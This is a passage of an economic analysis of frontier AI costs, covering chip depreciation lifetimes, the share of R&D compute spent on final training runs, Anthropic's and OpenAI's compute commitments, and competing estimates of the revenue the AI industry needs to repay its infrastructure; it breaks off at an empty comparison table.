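The five-year life in this calculation is a disputed assumption. According to theCUBE Research, most companies that own AI servers spread their cost over six years, although some smaller cloud companies use shorter periods. theCUBE Research argues for six years because chips move to easier work as they age. In its account, a chip trains frontier models for its first two years, serves users of premium services for the next two, and then does less demanding work.

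The investor Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, rejects such long lives. A longer assumed life raises reported annual profits without bringing in more cash. Burry called stretching depreciation "one of the most common frauds in the modern era", as Fortune (2025) reports, and estimated that the largest technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

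*Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), reaches a similar view by looking at the hardware. It argues that heat and electrical stress wear chips out, and that newer chips make them obsolete even sooner. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200, for example, generates responses for users four to five times as fast as the H100. On this evidence, the CITP researchers think the accounting life of chips is at least twice their real life.

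A chip can also lose its value while it still works. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that there is no reason to run a chip once its electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output. The paper also examines rental prices, since strong demand for old chips should keep their rents high. In December 2025, it judged that the prices it could find did not support the industry's claims.

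The research firm Alpine Macro disagreed that month, according to Fortune. It pointed out that better software had made Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as at its launch, and that growing use of AI kept older chips in use. CoreWeave, which rents out chips, says that its A100s and older V100s still earn good returns. But CoreWeave borrows against its chips, so it has an interest in persuading lenders that the chips last.

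Rental prices in 2026 have favoured the longer estimates of chip life. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (April 2026), most observers before late 2025 expected rents for Hopper chips to fall sharply as Blackwell arrived. Instead, rents recovered, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open until August or September. SemiAnalysis reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose 40% from its low in October 2025. Princeton CITP had therefore looked at prices only two months after that low.

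However, a shortage can make almost any working chip valuable. Nvidia expects supply to fall short of demand until at least January 2028. A cluster bought for a run in 2030 would reach the disputed years of its life, about 2033 to 2036, when chips may be plentiful again. The 2026 prices show that old chips can keep their value while new ones are scarce, but six-year depreciation schedules assume that old chips will stay valuable even if the shortage ends.

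A chip that still works has not necessarily paid for itself. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) says that old chips in service do not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied to the critics in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. That may be true, but a productive chip can still earn too little to cover its remaining depreciation.

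For the $200 billion cluster, a three-year life would raise the charge for a six-month run from $20 billion to $33 billion, while a six-year life would lower it to $17 billion. Overestimating the equipment's life is therefore a more expensive mistake than underestimating it. The purchase price is the same however long the chips last, but a developer whose chips last three years has less time to earn it back before buying replacements. Epoch AI similarly estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $13 billion a year, including the cost of capital, if the equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

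### How the forecasts have moved

Forecasters have substantially raised their estimates of what training will cost in 2030. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) gave 2040 as its best estimate of when a single run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of 2021 US GDP, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062. Simply extending the past growth rate gave 2032.

The current projection of $200 billion in 2030 is a purchase price, while the 2023 best guess of $233 billion ten years later was an amortised cost, which assumed that developers replaced their hardware every two years. On the 2023 assumptions, a six-month run on a $200 billion cluster would cost $50 billion, so the best guess may not have been ten years too late.

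| Basis | Amortised cost of the largest run in 2030, two-year hardware life |
|---|---|
| Best guess in 2023 | $3.8 billion |
| Past growth extended in 2023 | About $27 billion |
| $200 billion cluster, used for six months | $50 billion |

The best guess started from $380 million in 2025, which fits Epoch AI's later estimate of hundreds of millions. Its 2030 figure is low because of the assumption that costs would grow by a factor of only 1.6 a year after that, partly on the grounds that spending could not keep rising so quickly. Developers' building plans since then show no such slowdown, and simply extending past growth gives a figure much closer to current projections than the best guess.

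Meyer reports that by April 2024 Epoch AI's median projection for 2030 was $140 billion of hardware, but does not make clear whether this was the purchase price or the amortised cost. If it was the purchase price, the projection rose by about 40% over the next year and a half. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called the $140 billion "a naive extrapolation based on historical data".

The $200 billion is also an extrapolation, and the growth behind it has to end at some point. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, calculated in 2023 that if the trend at the time continued, the hardware for one frontier model could cost more than annual US GDP by around the mid-2030s. If budgets stop growing before 2030, the cautious forecasters of 2023 will have been wrong mainly about when the growth would end.

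## Adding the rest of the developer's computing bill

The six-month run on the $200 billion cluster has an amortised cost of $20 billion, but the developer must also earn enough to cover experiments, unreleased models, inference and staff. At the few companies that have disclosed enough to check, the final run is a small part of the total cost.

### What comes before the final run

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, and about $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the R&D spending, or a tenth, went to the final training runs of models it released.

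The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. They listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which would put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at $2 billion. If it meant three, total R&D compute would be $6 billion instead of $5 billion. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year.

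Epoch AI priced the final runs separately. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With values near the middle of those ranges, the run cost:

60,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours × $2 = $346 million

Even with every input at the top of its range, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D bill.

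One company in one year could be unusual, so *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats the calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share is about 12%, which is a lower bound because total spending still includes the experiments for those models.

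The rest of the money pays for experiments at various scales, text that models generate to train other models, and full models that the company decides not to release. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. The final run therefore accounts for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

These shares imply that total R&D compute costs 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs, while Cottier and colleagues put the total cost of developing a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. Cottier and colleagues counted only the work behind one model, whereas a company's whole R&D budget also covers ideas that reach customers years later or never. The developer test should use the whole budget because the developer also has to pay for ideas that fail.

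The ratio can also change quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI projected about $9 billion of R&D compute for 2025, up from $5 billion. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, so the share of R&D compute spent on final runs probably fell.

A company that learns what worked elsewhere can also skip many exploratory experiments, so Denain and Wu expected developers behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their computing budgets on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally. If it does, the leading developer has to recover its research costs from customers whom an imitator could serve at lower cost.

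### Inference, staff and other costs

Epoch AI has also broken down total spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. The OpenAI column covers compute only.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
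| Staff and other costs | n/a | $2.9 billion | $134 million | $120 million |

Inference accounted for 5% of Z.ai's compute spending, 21% of MiniMax's, 26% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. The share tends to rise as a developer gains customers. By 2025 OpenAI was splitting its compute about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Inference costs are easier to bear than R&D costs because they rise and fall with sales, whereas a developer pays for R&D whether or not anybody buys the result.

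Anthropic's column is an estimate based on press reports from near the end of 2025, which can now be checked against the company's own accounts. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, cites Reuters' account of a draft prospectus that put compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion for the year. Epoch AI's two compute figures come close, adding up to $6.8 billion, but its total of $9.7 billion is further below the reported operating expenses of $12.65 billion. Staff and other costs were therefore about $5.3 billion, nearly twice the estimate.

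Those costs are still at least as important. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which implies expenses of about $17.5 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up $9.9 billion of that and everything else $7.7 billion, or 44%. Some of the $7.7 billion is pay in shares, which uses no cash but is still a cost to shareholders.

OpenAI's bill leaves out the inference Microsoft runs for its own customers, using OpenAI's models on Microsoft's machines. Including it would add roughly 25% to OpenAI's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that OpenAI used to receive 20% of Microsoft's revenue from serving these models but has received none since April 2026. Leaving out both the compute and the revenue is now consistent.

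### How fast the bill is growing

Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic's own figures match the estimate, since its annual rate of spending rose by a factor of 91 in a little over three years, which is a factor of 4.2 a year.

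Anthropic's compute bill tripled in 2025, then rose 77% in the third quarter of 2026, a pace that would amount to nearly tenfold growth over a year. About $5 billion of that quarter's compute was short-term capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Annualising the quarter could therefore overstate lasting spending, unless Anthropic replaces the short-term capacity with longer contracts.

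OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, so estimates of its spending rely on press reports and statements by its executives. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. On these figures, spending grew 2.4 times in 2025, from the $6.8 billion for 2024, and would grow 3.1 times in 2026.

OpenAI has also disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can draw: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Using the specifications of Nvidia's chips and an assumed mix of old and new ones, Epoch AI estimates that this power could run about 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had an average of about 1.06 million during 2025, its $16 billion of spending works out to roughly $1.70 an hour for each. That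 is a plausible rent, so the power figures and the spending reports support each other.

Neither growth rate can last until 2030. If Anthropic's bill kept quadrupling every year from $40 billion a year, it would reach $10 trillion a year by the third quarter of 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so for now their compute can grow faster than the world's total if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI calculates that if the two started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would be using about 80% within five years. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the industry's capital expenditure, already close to $1 trillion a year, would have to more than double annually.

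### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Signed contracts are a better guide to 2030 than the trend, but the published totals for Anthropic range from $518 billion to $901 billion. The lowest total comes from the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September 2026. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) lists the contracts that make up that total.

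| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | April 2026 – July 2033 | No, it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 – April 2036 | No, it must pay any shortfall |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 – May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract |
| Broadcom-related equipment leases | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
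| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | To 2029 | Mostly, on 90 days' notice |
| AMD | Over $20 billion | n/a | n/a |

The six amounts add up to $518 billion. The first four, which Anthropic can hardly escape, come to $414 billion, or 80%.

On 26 October, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. The space for total committed spending was blank, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), so reporters had to calculate their own totals from figures that partly overlapped. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), published a day apart in the same magazine, gave different totals.

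Tully's total of $630 billion covered seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases, and he classed 70% of it, or $441 billion, as non-cancellable. The total was $112 billion higher than in the September draft, but the part Anthropic could not cancel was only about $27 billion higher.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, added up the amounts for each partner and reached about $800 billion, compared with Tully's $630 billion. The most likely source of the difference is an arrangement with Google for more of its chips between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic estimated that this arrangement would cost $125 billion to $150 billion but left it out of its table of obligations because the price was not fixed. Adding that estimate to Tully's figure gives $755 billion to $780 billion.

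Anthropic filled in the blank with $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised the figure to $900.9 billion on 10 November. This total is broader than the earlier ones because it includes leases on data centres that have yet to open and agreements signed since June, some of which run for 20 years. It excludes contracts without a fixed price, which Anthropic expected to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion. Including them would bring the total above $1 trillion.

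Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is less certain. Those agreements either include a right to terminate or depend on conditions such as the supplier finding finance or getting permits. The other $682 billion, 76% of the total, is the best current figure for what Anthropic cannot easily cancel, and the payments run until 2045. Some of that still depends on delivery; for example, Anthropic can drop any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to supply.

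The total could also turn out too low. Some of the 20-year power arrangements pass the cost of fuel on to Anthropic without a cap, so a rise in gas prices would increase the bill.

### From a total to a yearly bill

Comparing a commitment with a year's revenue requires spreading it over the years in which payments fall due, most simply by dividing it by the length of the contract. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, does this for the minimums in the amended filing and gets $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft, a total of about $34 billion. The Broadcom-related leases come to $32 billion a year, nearly as much as the three clouds combined, because Anthropic pays for them over only five years.

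An annual average is misleading for a whole portfolio of contracts. The $900.9 billion is spread over a little more than 19 years, an average of $47 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the amounts due in the first year and by the end of 2030, which show a much higher bill than that average.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
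|---|---|---|
| October 2026 – September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 – December 2030 | $381 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 – 2045 | $449 billion | $30 billion |

The simple average is well under half of the yearly bill for 2028 to 2030, and the bill drops after 2030. Chip leases last about five years and power contracts up to 20, so many of the payments left in the 2030s will be for buildings and electricity. Anthropic will have to buy or lease new chips to use them, so the drop doesn't mean that it expects to need less compute.

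Signed contracts also exclude spending the company hasn't yet committed to. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would spend about $100 billion in the four quarters after September 2026, and existing commitments would cover only 70% of that.

OpenAI has given two totals for its computing bill, and they are not directly comparable. In November 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That was the long-run cost of roughly 30 gigawatts of capacity, including preliminary agreements with chip suppliers as well as firm contracts. In early 2026 OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, which is a shorter period.

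The total fell by more than half, from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, but the new figure covers fewer years, so the annual average fell less, from $175 billion to $120 billion. OpenAI may not have cut its plans at all. It could spend $600 billion from 2026 to 2030 and the other $800 billion from 2031 to 2033, at $267 billion a year. If spending starts at $50 billion in 2026 and totals $600 billion over five years, it has to grow by about 45% a year, reaching roughly $220 billion in 2030. The rise from there to $267 billion would be modest.

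A forecast of OpenAI's capacity fits the $600 billion less well. The company expected to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. In 2025 it paid about $13 billion for each gigawatt it used. If it grows from 5.5 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 12 at the end of 2027 and still pays that price, it would spend about $320 billion by the end of 2028. That would leave $140 billion a year for 2029 and 2030, less than the $156 billion it would spend in 2028. Either OpenAI plans to stop adding capacity at that point, it expects gigawatts to become much cheaper, or it will spend more than $600 billion.

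### Counting the same equipment once

Adding developers' commitments to hyperscalers' capital expenditure, as commentators sometimes do to get a total for the AI industry, counts the same equipment twice. Suppose a hyperscaler spends $38 billion on a one-gigawatt data centre and rents it to a developer for five years at $10 billion a year. The hyperscaler reports $38 billion of capital expenditure and the developer reports a $50 billion commitment. These add up to $88 billion, but the developer's customers only have to supply $50 billion for the compute. Out of that, the hyperscaler recovers its $38 billion, pays about $4.5 billion in running costs and keeps $7.5 billion.

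People often add a third figure to the sum, the backlog that hyperscalers publish, which is the value of signed contracts they have yet to fulfil. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon is also about 19% of the $578 billion backlog that Amazon's cloud business reported in September 2026, and Amazon's spending on the data centres appears again as capital expenditure.

Anthropic is an extreme case of this arrangement. According to Global Data Center Hub, it spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but had signed $321 billion of leases that had yet to begin. Anthropic expects to buy more of its own equipment in future, and that spending would add to the total.

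The developer test should use what the developer pays, whether as rent or as the cost of its own equipment. The industry test should use the sum of capital expenditure, running costs and a return on the capital, excluding rent.

Even after double counting is removed, only part of hyperscaler spending should be attributed to frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest served smaller developers, other cloud customers, and systems such as social media feeds and ad selection.

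### The yearly bill in the 2030 example

If the $20 billion run on the $200 billion cluster accounted for a tenth of the developer's R&D compute spending, as at OpenAI in 2024, R&D compute would cost $200 billion a year. If it accounted for the same share as at MiniMax, R&D compute would cost $88 billion. If the developer spent an equal amount on inference, its total compute bill would be between $177 billion and $400 billion a year.

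The upper figure is far above anything a developer has announced; OpenAI's plan implies roughly $220 billion in 2030. A final run that takes 20% of R&D compute fits that plan better. The example therefore uses $100 billion a year for R&D compute, of which $80 billion goes to experiments, unreleased models and other research. Spending the same amount on inference would bring the compute bill to $200 billion a year, which equals the cluster's purchase price only by coincidence. A developer that rents its cluster could pay more, since the $20 billion for the final run is an owner's cost.

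These figures already include the cluster's depreciation, which is $40 billion a year. The six-month final run accounts for $20 billion of that. The other $20 billion is part of the bill for running experiments or serving customers, which the cluster does for the rest of the year.

Staff and other costs are harder to project. Anthropic is already spending about $31 billion a year on them. If they kept their 44% share of expenses, they would add $157 billion to a compute bill of $200 billion. But salaries will probably grow more slowly than computing costs, and if the share fell to one third, staff and other costs would add $100 billion. With $100 billion of R&D compute, the total would be $200 billion a year, excluding the cost of serving customers. That is ten times the amortised cost of the final training run.

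## Working out the revenue required

The calculation starts with the yearly charge needed to repay the developer's $200 billion cluster, plus a return, within the equipment's working life. It then scales that charge up to cover all the company's costs.

### The yearly charge for the cluster

Suppose the developer pays its investors an equal amount, A, at the end of each year for L years, and they want a return of r a year. Money that arrives later is worth less to them, because they could have invested it elsewhere in the meantime. At 10%, a dollar due in five years is worth 62 cents today. The payments cover the capital cost, K, if their values today add up to K:

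K = A ÷ (1 + r) + A ÷ (1 + r)² + … + A ÷ (1 + r)ᴸ

Multiplying both sides by (1 + r) moves every payment a year closer. Subtracting the original line from the new one then cancels everything on the right except the first and last terms:

K × r = A × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᴸ)

Dividing by the bracket gives the yearly charge:

A = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᴸ)

Banks use the same formula to set the repayments on a fixed-rate mortgage. For a $200 billion cluster with a five-year life and a 10% return, the charge is $20 billion ÷ 0.379, or about $53 billion a year. The return takes up 38% of the first payment but only 9% of the last, because the developer owes less capital each year:

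| Year | Capital still owed at start | Return at 10% | Capital repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 billion | $20.0 billion | $32.8 billion |
| 2 | $167 billion | $16.7 billion | $36.0 billion |
| 3 | $131 billion | $13.1 billion | $39.6 billion |
| 4 | $92 billion | $9.2 billion | $43.6 billion |
| 5 | $48 billion | $4.8 billion | $48.0 billion |

A quicker method is to add a fifth of the purchase price to a 10% return on the full price, which gives $60 billion a year. This is slightly too high because it includes a return on money investors have already got back.

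### From the charge to the developer's revenue

Let s be the cluster's share of the developer's spending on compute, and c be compute's share of all its costs. Then:

Required revenue = A ÷ s ÷ c

If the cluster accounts for a third of the compute bill, the whole bill is about $158 billion a year. If compute is 80% of all costs, the developer needs about $198 billion of revenue a year to cover them. The compute bill already includes inference, so dividing by the gross margin as well would count the cost of serving customers twice.

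Each row below changes one input and keeps the others at their base values.

| Case | Yearly charge for the cluster | Required revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Base: $200 billion, 10%, five years, s = 1/3, c = 80% | $53 billion | $198 billion |
| Three-year life | $80 billion | $302 billion |
| Eight-year life | $37 billion | $141 billion |
| $380 billion cluster | $100 billion | $376 billion |
| No return, only the money back | $40 billion | $150 billion |
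| 20% return | $67 billion | $251 billion |
| Cluster is half of compute | $53 billion | $132 billion |
| Cluster is a quarter of compute | $53 billion | $264 billion |
| Compute is 56% of costs | $53 billion | $283 billion |

Required revenue depends less on the rate of return than on how long the equipment lasts. Raising the return from 10% to 20% adds about a quarter, while shortening the equipment's life from five years to three adds half. Errors in the assumptions also multiply. For example, a $380 billion cluster that lasted three years would need $573 billion in revenue.

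The required revenue of $376 billion for the more expensive cluster is probably too high, because the cluster's $380 billion price includes buildings, which outlast the chips. If 68% of that price is for hardware that lasts five years and the rest is for assets that last 20, the required revenue falls to about $309 billion.

### Which inputs are assumptions

All five inputs are assumptions, though some have better support than others. The $200 billion price assumes a past trend will continue, and the life of AI chips is in dispute. A 10% return is a common choice for this kind of estimate, but a developer with no record of steady profits might have to offer its shareholders more. Lenders usually accept a lower return than shareholders, so the right rate also depends on how much of the money is borrowed.

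No developer publishes the share of its compute spending that goes to its largest cluster. If a developer splits its compute evenly between research and inference and uses its largest cluster only for research, then putting one third of its compute spending into that cluster means doing two thirds of its research computing there. That share is high, though possible for a company that concentrates its equipment.

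The assumption that compute makes up 80% of costs is harder to defend. Compute was 58% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 and 56% in the third quarter of 2026, so the share isn't yet rising. The base case leaves the developer only about $40 billion for staff and other non-compute costs in 2030, and Anthropic is already spending about $31 billion a year on these.

Adding up the developer's costs directly gives a figure higher than $198 billion. In the running example, the developer spends $200 billion a year on compute, including $40 billion for wear on the cluster, and at least $100 billion on staff and other costs. Replacing the $40 billion with the $53 billion charge brings the total to at least $313 billion, assuming the rest of the compute is rented at prices that already include a return for its owners. If staff and other costs come to $157 billion, the total is $370 billion.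 The $198 billion figure therefore applies to a lean developer, and one that spends like today's developers would need at least 50% more revenue.

Electricity adds a little to the cost. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $0.9 billion a year to run, on top of the $38 billion it costs to build. At that ratio, a $200 billion cluster would cost about $5 billion a year to run. Including that running cost in the charge would raise required revenue from $198 billion to about $216 billion.

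Equal payments also assume that the equipment earns as much in its fifth year as in its first. If newer chips reduce what the cluster can earn by 28% a year, the rate at which Cottier and colleagues assume hardware loses value, the cluster has to earn more while it is new. The first year's charge would then be $86 billion instead of $53 billion, and the last year's would be $23 billion. Required revenue in the first year would be about $324 billion, more than a three-year life would imply.

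### Estimates that start from spending

Several firms have made a similar calculation for the whole AI industry, and their answers range from $600 billion to $6 trillion. David Cahn, of the venture capital firm Sequoia, used the simplest method. His first estimate, in September 2023, was $200 billion, and Sequoia's *AI’s $600B Question* updated it in June 2024.

Cahn started with Nvidia's forecast annual revenue rate, which his answer implies was about $150 billion. He doubled it because chips made up about half the cost of a data centre, with the rest going on energy, buildings and backup generators. He doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a gross margin of 50%. The result is the revenue those companies would need to collect from their own customers. He compared it with generous guesses of AI revenue, such as $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple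 and Meta, and found a gap of $500 billion.

The $600 billion is "lifetime revenue" for each year of spending on chips, according to the 2023 article, which Buteau quotes in notes on Cahn's work. People often read the figure as a yearly requirement, but if the equipment lasts five years, one year's purchases have to bring in $120 billion a year. The yearly requirement reaches $600 billion only after the industry has bought equipment at the same rate for five years, when all five years' purchases are in use together.

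Cahn's method requires a data centre that costs $1 to bring in $2, with the second dollar paying for salaries, research and any profit. It doesn't specify a return on capital. A company with no salaries or research to pay for would earn about 29% a year over five years. Real developers spend heavily on both, so their return could be anything below that.

The same rule gives $1.7 trillion when applied to Nvidia's latest quarter, in which data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion. The first doubling is now probably too large, because Nvidia supplies a larger share of what goes into a data centre than it used to. Nvidia says it receives $40 billion of the $60 billion that a gigawatt costs, and using that ratio would reduce the answer to about $1.3 trillion. Neither estimate includes chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

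The consulting firm Bain used a different shortcut, the ratio of capital expenditure to revenue. Its *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) projected that the world would need 200 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, half of it in the US, and that building the data centres would cost about $500 billion a year. Bain's analysis found that cloud companies can sustain capital expenditure of about a quarter of their revenue, so spending $500 billion a year would require $2 trillion in annual revenue.

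To see how much of this was within reach, Bain estimated how much money businesses could redirect, rather than counting sales of AI products. If businesses moved all their on-premises computing to the cloud and put their savings from AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research into data centres, the total would still be $800 billion short. Bain's press release, *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025), describes the whole sum as new revenue, but by the report's reckoning $1.2 trillion of it could come from existing budgets and savings.

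The quarter-of-revenue rule doesn't include an explicit return either. It reflects what cloud companies earn when they are doing well, after paying for staff, software, electricity and sales. If capital spending held steady at $500 billion a year, and the equipment lasted five years and earned a 10% return, the annual equipment charge would be about $660 billion. Bain's revenue figure is three times that.

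The rule also suits a mature business better than a young one. A company building for future customers can spend far more than a quarter of its revenue for a while without wasting money, if those customers arrive. Bain's $2 trillion is therefore best read as the annual revenue the industry would need for $500 billion a year to become a normal level of spending.

Bain's September 2026 estimate is three times as large, at $6 trillion a year by 2031. Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, reports that Bain now expects annual spending on AI infrastructure, including upgrades to existing data centres, to reach $1.5 trillion by then. Bain kept the ratio of spending to revenue at about 25%, so the revenue required rose in proportion to the spending.

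This time Bain did estimate sales. It thinks that existing kinds of AI product could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year by 2031:

| Source of revenue | Bain's estimate for 2031 |
|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions and advertising | $200–400 billion |
| Business uses such as software development, sales and customer service | $1–1.4 trillion |
| Chatbots that carry ads and replace much of web search | $100–200 billion or more |
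| Self-driving vehicles, drones and industrial automation | $400 billion |
| Robots, simulations and digital models of physical systems | $900 billion |

Only the first two rows count as existing products. Even the top of every range adds up to only $3.3 trillion. The other $2.7 trillion would have to come from products not yet on sale, such as new medicines and battery materials. The definition of AI revenue is also very broad, since little of what a customer pays for a self-driving taxi or a robot would go to the developer of a frontier model.

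Bain projects total data-centre spending of $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion by 2030, and separately says that the industry will need nearly $6 trillion of revenue every year. The title of its article, *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026), makes the two figures easy to confuse.

### Estimates that start from a required return

JPMorgan's research department published its estimate in November 2025, in a report on how companies would finance AI spending. Aliaga cites its figure of $650 billion a year in revenue for a 10% return, and its comparison of that sum to $35 a month from every iPhone user. The bank expected businesses to pay most of the total.

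JPMorgan's estimate of $650 billion a year is based on more than $5 trillion of investment over five years, so each dollar invested has to bring in only 13 cents a year. At a 10% return, that revenue would take about 15 years to repay the capital, even if running the data centres cost nothing. A 15-year payback could work for buildings and power stations, but not for chips that last five or six years. If 68% of the $5 trillion is hardware with a five-year life and the rest lasts 20 years, repaying the capital at the same return takes nearly $1.1 trillion a year, before running costs. JPMorgan's estimate is therefore too low as a measure of what AI companies must collect from customers.

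JPMorgan has since raised its forecast of spending through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Scaling the required revenue in proportion gives about $700 billion. JPMorgan expects debt to fund $4.1 trillion of the spending, which is a reason to use a lower return, but the chips would still need replacing just as often.

A model by Columbia Business School professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh comes closest to the formula used for the single cluster. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) describes the October 2026 version, which covers nearly $9 trillion of US investment between 2025 and 2032. That investment would bring 188 gigawatts into operation, after allowing for projects that developers cancel or shrink. Computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of a typical site and lasts six years.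 The required return is 10%, calculated as if there were no debt, and half of revenue remains after operating costs.

On those inputs, the capacity needs $3.55 trillion of revenue a year once it is fully running. The formula gives almost the same answer, $3.46 trillion. Two thirds of the $9 trillion is charged over six years and the rest over 20, which this report assumes is the life of the buildings and power systems. That makes the yearly charge $1.73 trillion, which is then doubled to cover operating costs.

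As with the single cluster, a shorter equipment life or a lower margin raises Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of required revenue. Cutting the life of the equipment to three years raises it to $5.7 trillion, and cutting the margin from a half to a third raises it to $5.38 trillion. He also warns that high prices during a shortage are a poor guide to prices after the data centres now under construction open. Cahn similarly argued in 2024 that renting out chips by the hour is a commodity business, where competition pushes prices down towards the cost of running the equipment unless there is a monopoly. Owners could then miss the required revenue even if customers used all of their capacity.

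The research firm Gartner produced the most pessimistic of the 2026 estimates. It calculates that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion in total revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their spending and financing costs and earn 12%, according to *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026). Gartner expects them to receive at most $3.6 trillion. It puts AI capital expenditure at $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030.

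Gartner counts only the money that reaches the owners of data centres. No more than 30% of what customers spend on AI will go towards the equipment, and the rest will stay with companies that sell software and services. At 30%, customers would have to spend about $28 trillion over six years for the owners to receive $8.5 trillion. That share is low for a frontier developer, since more than half of Anthropic's costs are compute, but it is more plausible for a software company that adds an AI feature to an existing product.

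The deadline makes Gartner's gap look larger than it would over the full life of the equipment. A data centre that opens in 2030 contributes only one year of sales, but Gartner's requirement appears to include its full cost. The $200 billion cluster, bought at the start of 2030, would look about $150 billion short at the end of that year even if it were earning exactly the required return. Gartner expects owners to reach a 12% return no earlier than the end of 2032, so part of the $4.9 trillion gap is a delay rather than a permanent loss.

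### Why the totals differ

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from how much spending each one covers. Cahn's $600 billion and JPMorgan's $650 billion are similar, but Cahn's pays for about $300 billion of data centres and JPMorgan's for more than $5 trillion. Dividing each revenue requirement by the cost of the equipment it has to support removes this difference. For Cahn's and Bain's estimates, this requires assuming that equipment lasts five years and spending stays level.

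| Estimate | Spending covered | Revenue required | Return | Yearly revenue per dollar of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
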